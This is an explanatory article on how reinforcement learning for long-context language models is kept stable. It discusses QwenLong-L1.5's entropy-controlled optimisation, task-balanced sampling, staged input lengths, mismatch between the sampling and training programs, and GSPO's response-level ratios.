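When an agent searches for passages or a model reads a long document, its responses to the same question draw on a shared text. *QwenLong-L1.5* uses ROUGE-L to measure how much wording correct and wrong responses to the same question have in common. The score was 27.71 on AIME problems, with inputs of 180 tokens on average, and 45.37 on DocMath, with inputs of 20,100 tokens. The paper attributes the higher overlap on DocMath to the shared document. Every response has to find and repeat the same facts, so a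 wrong response contains many correct steps.

In the company reports example, a rollout may handle the 2021 correction properly but miss the warehouse and answer 28 percent. GRPO then penalises the correct step along with the mistake. It also rewards that step in correct rollouts, which makes the harm less systematic. If two of eight rollouts are correct, and all eight include the step in the same words, the upward pushes total 2 × 1.73 and the downward pushes total 6 × 0.58, so they cancel. Over many groups, GRPO rewards a step more than it penalises it if the step makes success more likely.

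But an update from a single group can discourage a useful step. Suppose only one of the two correct rollouts spells out the correction, while five of the six wrong ones do. The total push on that step is then 1.73 − 2.89, or −1.15. The overlap between correct and wrong answers therefore adds noise to the updates, and because the answers are so similar, a push against one also affects the others.

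The two scores come from AIME and DocMath, which differ in the type of task as well as the length of the inputs. Testing short and long versions of the same questions would isolate the effect of length.

### Leaving out some of the penalties

The Alibaba team responded with what it calls negative-gradient clipping, which removes some of the updates that make wrong rollouts less likely. Ordinary clipping limits how far a token's probability can move, while this method leaves some tokens out of the update entirely. One version skips a token in a wrong rollout if the token's entropy is above a threshold. Another skips the whole rollout if its average entropy is above a threshold.

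There are two reasons to target high-entropy tokens. In wrong rollouts, tokens with higher entropy almost always had larger gradients, with a rank correlation of 0.96. High entropy also tends to mark places where the policy is exploring, perhaps before it corrects an earlier mistake, and heavy penalties there could make it stop exploring.

The team also tested the opposite rule, skipping tokens or rollouts with low entropy. Both rules kept entropy from rising, so stability seems to depend on how many penalties are removed as well as which ones. Removing too many made entropy fall too far, and the policy stopped exploring. The run that skipped low-entropy rollouts scored 56.66 at step 30 and 55.47 at step 40.

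Adaptive entropy-controlled policy optimisation (AEPO) switches the penalties on and off during training. If the average entropy of a batch rises above an upper limit, AEPO drops every rollout with a negative advantage and trains only on the better ones. If entropy falls below a lower limit, AEPO restores the penalties.

A choice between two tokens shows why this works. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the entropy is 0.61. Reinforcing the likelier token until the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 lowers the entropy to 0.50, while penalising it until they are 0.6 and 0.4 raises the entropy to 0.67. (Penalising an unlikely token has the opposite effect, so the rule holds only on average.)

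While the penalties are off, wrong answers do not directly change the policy. An answer of 28 percent becomes less likely only because training makes correct answers more likely. The Alibaba team regards AEPO as a way to stabilise training rather than a solution, which would have to determine how much each token contributed to the result.

### Mixed tasks and uneven rewards

Long-document datasets combine very different tasks. *QwenLong-L1.5* used five types: multiple choice, questions that combine facts from several documents, general reading comprehension, memory of dialogues, and calculations over many documents. Each batch contained 128 questions. If one type makes up 10 percent of the data, random sampling will usually put between 6 and 20 of its questions in a batch, so the tasks that dominate an update keep changing. The paper links these changes to a rapid rise in entropy during plain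 GRPO.

Task-balanced sampling puts the same number of questions of each type in every batch. Before training, the team also balanced the difficulty of the questions from each source, using the starting model's success rate. Entropy became steadier, but responses still grew much longer.

The tasks also have different reward scales. Most rewards are 0 or 1, but retrieval tasks can give any score in between. Suppose half the rollouts in a retrieval group score 0.80 and the other half 0.82. The group's standard deviation is 0.01, so GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if half had scored 0 and half had scored 1. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead would mix the scales of all five tasks.

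The team therefore divided by the standard deviation of all rewards for the same task in the batch, while still subtracting the group's average reward. If that standard deviation is 0.3, the advantages in the example shrink to −0.03 and +0.03. This standard deviation is usually larger than the group's own, which makes the updates smaller. In the team's runs, this kept entropy and response length under control.

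### What each change added

The team tested these changes on Qwen3-4B-Thinking with six long-context benchmarks. The last column of the table leaves out MRCR, which resembles part of the training data.

| Training | Average of six tests | Average without MRCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 52.79 | 55.38 |
| GRPO | 56.07 | 59.11 |
| GRPO with task-balanced sampling | 56.86 | 57.91 |
| The same, divided by the standard deviation of the batch | 57.45 | 59.26 |
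| The same, divided by the standard deviation of the task | 58.62 | 59.70 |
| GRPO, skipping low-entropy tokens in wrong rollouts | 55.56 | 59.42 |
| GRPO, skipping high-entropy tokens in wrong rollouts | 57.02 | 59.18 |
| GRPO, skipping high-entropy wrong rollouts | 57.36 | 60.57 |
| AEPO | 59.36 | 61.65 |

AEPO improved on GRPO most consistently, by an average of 3.29 points across all six tests and 2.54 points without MRCR. Task-balanced sampling raised the six-test average only because the MRCR score rose from 40.90 to 51.66. The average on the other five tests fell by more than a point, and adding task-level normalisation then brought it slightly above plain GRPO's.

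Whether training skips high-entropy or low-entropy tokens also seems to matter less when MRCR is excluded. *QwenLong-L1.5* concludes that skipping high-entropy tokens works better, but skipping low-entropy tokens did slightly better on the other five tests. Each row seems to come from one training run, so gaps of less than a point could easily be due to chance. The paper also doesn't specify whether the AEPO run included task balancing.

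### Lengthening the inputs in stages

Long inputs can also push entropy too low. Wan and colleagues compared reinforcement learning on short and long inputs before they designed QwenLong-L1. With long inputs, the reward rose more slowly and entropy fell further, so the policy explored less. The divergence between the policy and the reference model, which they measured but didn't penalise, also spiked. They attribute the spikes to longer outputs combined with inputs of very different lengths.

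This seems to conflict with *QwenLong-L1.5*, where entropy rose under plain GRPO. The starting models, the data and the number of updates per batch all differed. Long inputs evidently don't always push entropy in the same direction, which is a reason to prefer AEPO's two limits to a remedy that only lowers entropy or only raises it.

Wan and colleagues moved to long inputs gradually. They first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions with inputs of up to 20,000 tokens, then ran reinforcement learning at the same length. In the second phase, they trained on inputs of 20,000 to 60,000 tokens, along with the hardest examples from the first phase, which the base model had never solved. Plain GRPO can learn from those examples only if the policy has improved enough to solve them sometimes.

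They compared this schedule with a single phase that trained on all lengths at once. In the single phase, divergence fluctuated, entropy collapsed, and final scores were lower. The fine-tuning improved results in every setup they tried, made the reward rise faster and kept gradients smaller. The staged schedule helped less after fine-tuning, so the two remedies seem to overlap.

More fine-tuning before reinforcement learning didn't produce a better final score, though. Wan and colleagues first fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter model on shorter inputs, and reinforcement learning then took it to 68.2. When they instead fine-tuned it on 10,000 long-context examples, it started higher, at 67.1, but reinforcement learning raised it only to 67.4. They conclude that too much imitation can trap a model in a local optimum. But they trained the first model in stages and the second in a single phase,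 which may explain part of the difference.

QwenLong-L1.5 used three stages and allowed longer outputs as the inputs grew.

| Stage | Maximum input | Maximum output | Average score | MRCR | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 61.92 | 51.27 | 49.11 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 12,000 | 69.59 | 76.35 | 55.67 |
| 2 | 60,000 | 20,000 | 70.46 | 81.53 | 53.68 |
| 3 | 120,000 | 50,000 | 71.59 | 82.69 | 57.65 |

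The first stage produced almost four fifths of the gain, even though its inputs were no longer than 20,000 tokens. After that stage, the model already scored more than two points higher than one trained with plain GRPO. The table can't show how much lengthening the inputs in stages contributed, because the staged runs also used the other stabilising techniques, and further training might have helped without longer inputs. The team nevertheless presents the steady improvement as evidence for the staged schedule.

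The team also wanted the model to handle texts longer than its context window by reading them in pieces and keeping notes. Mixing these tasks with ordinary long inputs made training less stable, so the team left them out of this schedule and trained a separate copy of the model on them. That copy's average score on the ordinary tests fell from 71.59 to 68.53. Merging its parameters with those of the stage-3 model brought the average back up to 71.18 and preserved the new skill.

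### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

One cause of instability is that developers usually generate rollouts with a program built for speed, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute gradients with another, such as FSDP or Megatron. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two programs can give the same token different probabilities, even with identical parameters, because they differ in numerical precision and in the order in which they add numbers.

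The order of addition matters because computers round. In bfloat16, a common format for training, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice still gives 256. Adding the two ones first gives 258. Such differences can accumulate as a calculation passes through the layers of a network. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared the probabilities from the training and inference programs during GRPO with Qwen3-1.7B. They clearly differed, and in some places the two programs gave the highest probability to different tokens.

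The update then treats the rollouts as samples from the trainer's policy, although a slightly different policy generated them. This can happen even with one update per batch. QwenLong-L1.5 sets the probability ratio to exactly 1 because the parameters haven't changed, but that ignores any difference between the probabilities the two programs compute.

Sampling settings can add to the gap. Both QwenLong projects used top-p sampling at 0.95, which adds the most likely tokens one by one until they make up at least 95 percent of the probability, then discards the rest. The sampler then draws a token with a probability of 0.50 up to 52.6 percent of the time. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends that the sampler return the distribution it actually drew from.

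Mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive to small numerical differences. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. If two experts have router scores of 0.301 and 0.300 and only one more can be selected, a rounding difference can change which one it is. The token then passes through a different expert, and its probability may change substantially.

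*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* groups the remedies by where they act. Some reduce the numerical gap:

- Batch-invariant kernels are routines whose results don't depend on how many other requests the computer processes at the same time.
- FP16 training uses a number format with more significant digits than bfloat16.
- An FP32 output layer computes the final token scores at higher precision.
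- Router replay makes the trainer use recorded expert choices.

Other remedies leave the gap in place and correct for it by weighting each token by the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's. If the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.45 and the sampler gave it 0.50, the weight is 0.9. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* points out that this correction is incomplete, because it adjusts for the choice of the next token but not for the probability that the sampler generated the preceding text.

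Long documents might widen the gap, because attention sums contributions from tens of thousands of tokens, which leaves more room for rounding differences. The numerical fixes act on the arithmetic itself, so there is no obvious reason they would stop working on long inputs.

Deng and colleagues doubt that the mismatch explains the collapse of search agents, because PPO stayed comparatively stable in the same setting. But both explanations could be true, since a policy that already has low confidence is probably less able to withstand extra noise.

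### Why GSPO uses one ratio per response

Even with perfectly matched software, a mixture-of-experts model can become unstable when developers make several updates per batch. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that after one update to Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, about 10 percent of the experts activated for the same response had changed. The probability ratios that GRPO computes for individual tokens then fluctuated so much that training didn't converge properly.

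Alibaba's Qwen team first solved this with Routing Replay, which stores the old policy's choice of experts and makes the new policy use the same ones when computing the ratios. However, this method needs extra memory and communication between machines, and it can limit how much of the model's capacity training uses.

GSPO avoids the need for this by using one ratio per response:

s = [π(y|x) / π_old(y|x)]^(1/number of tokens)

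Zheng and colleagues argue that the correction should apply to the same unit as the reward, which scores the whole response. They also object that GRPO weights each token using a single sample, which gives a noisy estimate. This objection alone isn't decisive, because a noisy estimate can still be right on average and a batch contains many tokens. But the noise increases with the length of the response, and they report collapses that a model couldn't recover from, even when they returned to an earlier checkpoint and changed the settings.

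*Rethinking GSPO* (2025) credits GSPO's stability to the averaging. Suppose 100 tokens in a 1,000-token response switch experts, and the probability of each one doubles or halves at random. Their ratios of 2 and 0.5 are far outside the limits of 0.8 and 1.27 that the Qwen team set for GRPO in its experiment. But the average ratio for the whole response would typically be within 1 percent of 1.

But GSPO's limits are much tighter, at 0.9997 and 1.0004. A 1,000-token response reaches the upper limit when the whole response becomes about 1.5 times as likely. A deviation of 1 percent is far outside these limits, so averaging alone can't keep such a response in the update. GSPO excluded about 100 times the share of tokens that GRPO did, but it still learned faster.

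This suggests that strict clipping is what steadies the training. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested this by training Qwen3-30B-A3B on maths problems using GSPO's clipping, with and without its response-level weights. The learning curves mostly overlapped. The paper calls this evidence preliminary, but it is consistent with the arithmetic.

*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) warns that strict clipping may hold back useful updates and slow learning. It also argues that using one ratio per response hides which tokens deserve credit, and *HISPO* (2026) similarly criticises GSPO for treating a whole line of reasoning as one unit. GRPO has much the same weakness. GSPO also has the bias towards short answers that LUSPO was designed to remove.

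GSPO doesn't prevent likelihood displacement either. When Deng and colleagues used GSPO to train a search agent from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, it also collapsed, averaging 33.1 compared with 45.1 when they added LLDS. The model doesn't use a mixture of experts, so the problem GSPO was designed to solve was absent, but wrong rollouts still contained correct searches.

### Which remedies come from long-document training

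The Alibaba teams tested staged lengths, supervised warm-up, negative-gradient clipping, AEPO and task balancing on long documents. The evidence for GSPO and Routing Replay comes from mathematics and code, and the evidence for LLDS comes from search agents that read a few short passages at a time. Razin and colleagues tested removing preference pairs with similar responses, using short prompts.

A single recipe can combine several of these methods. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025), Motif Technologies' report on its own model, describes supervised fine-tuning at 16,000, 32,000 and then 64,000 tokens, followed by reinforcement learning with GSPO. But the reinforcement learning used maths, code and instruction-following tasks, so it doesn't test GSPO on long documents.

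Motif Technologies also reports that a recipe can fail to carry over between two versions of the same model. Settings that improved an earlier checkpoint's AIME 2024 result by about 18 percent gave no improvement, or even a decline, on the fine-tuned model. Moving a recipe from short maths problems to annual reports is a larger change, so a developer will probably need to tune it again.

QwenLong-L1.5, a mixture-of-experts model trained on inputs of up to 120,000 tokens, offers some evidence on models of this type. Its published recipe uses neither GSPO nor Routing Replay. It makes only one update per batch, so the policy being trained is still the one that generated the rollouts, and shifting experts can't disrupt GRPO's ratios. The drawback is that each batch of rollouts takes a lot of compute to generate but supports only one update.
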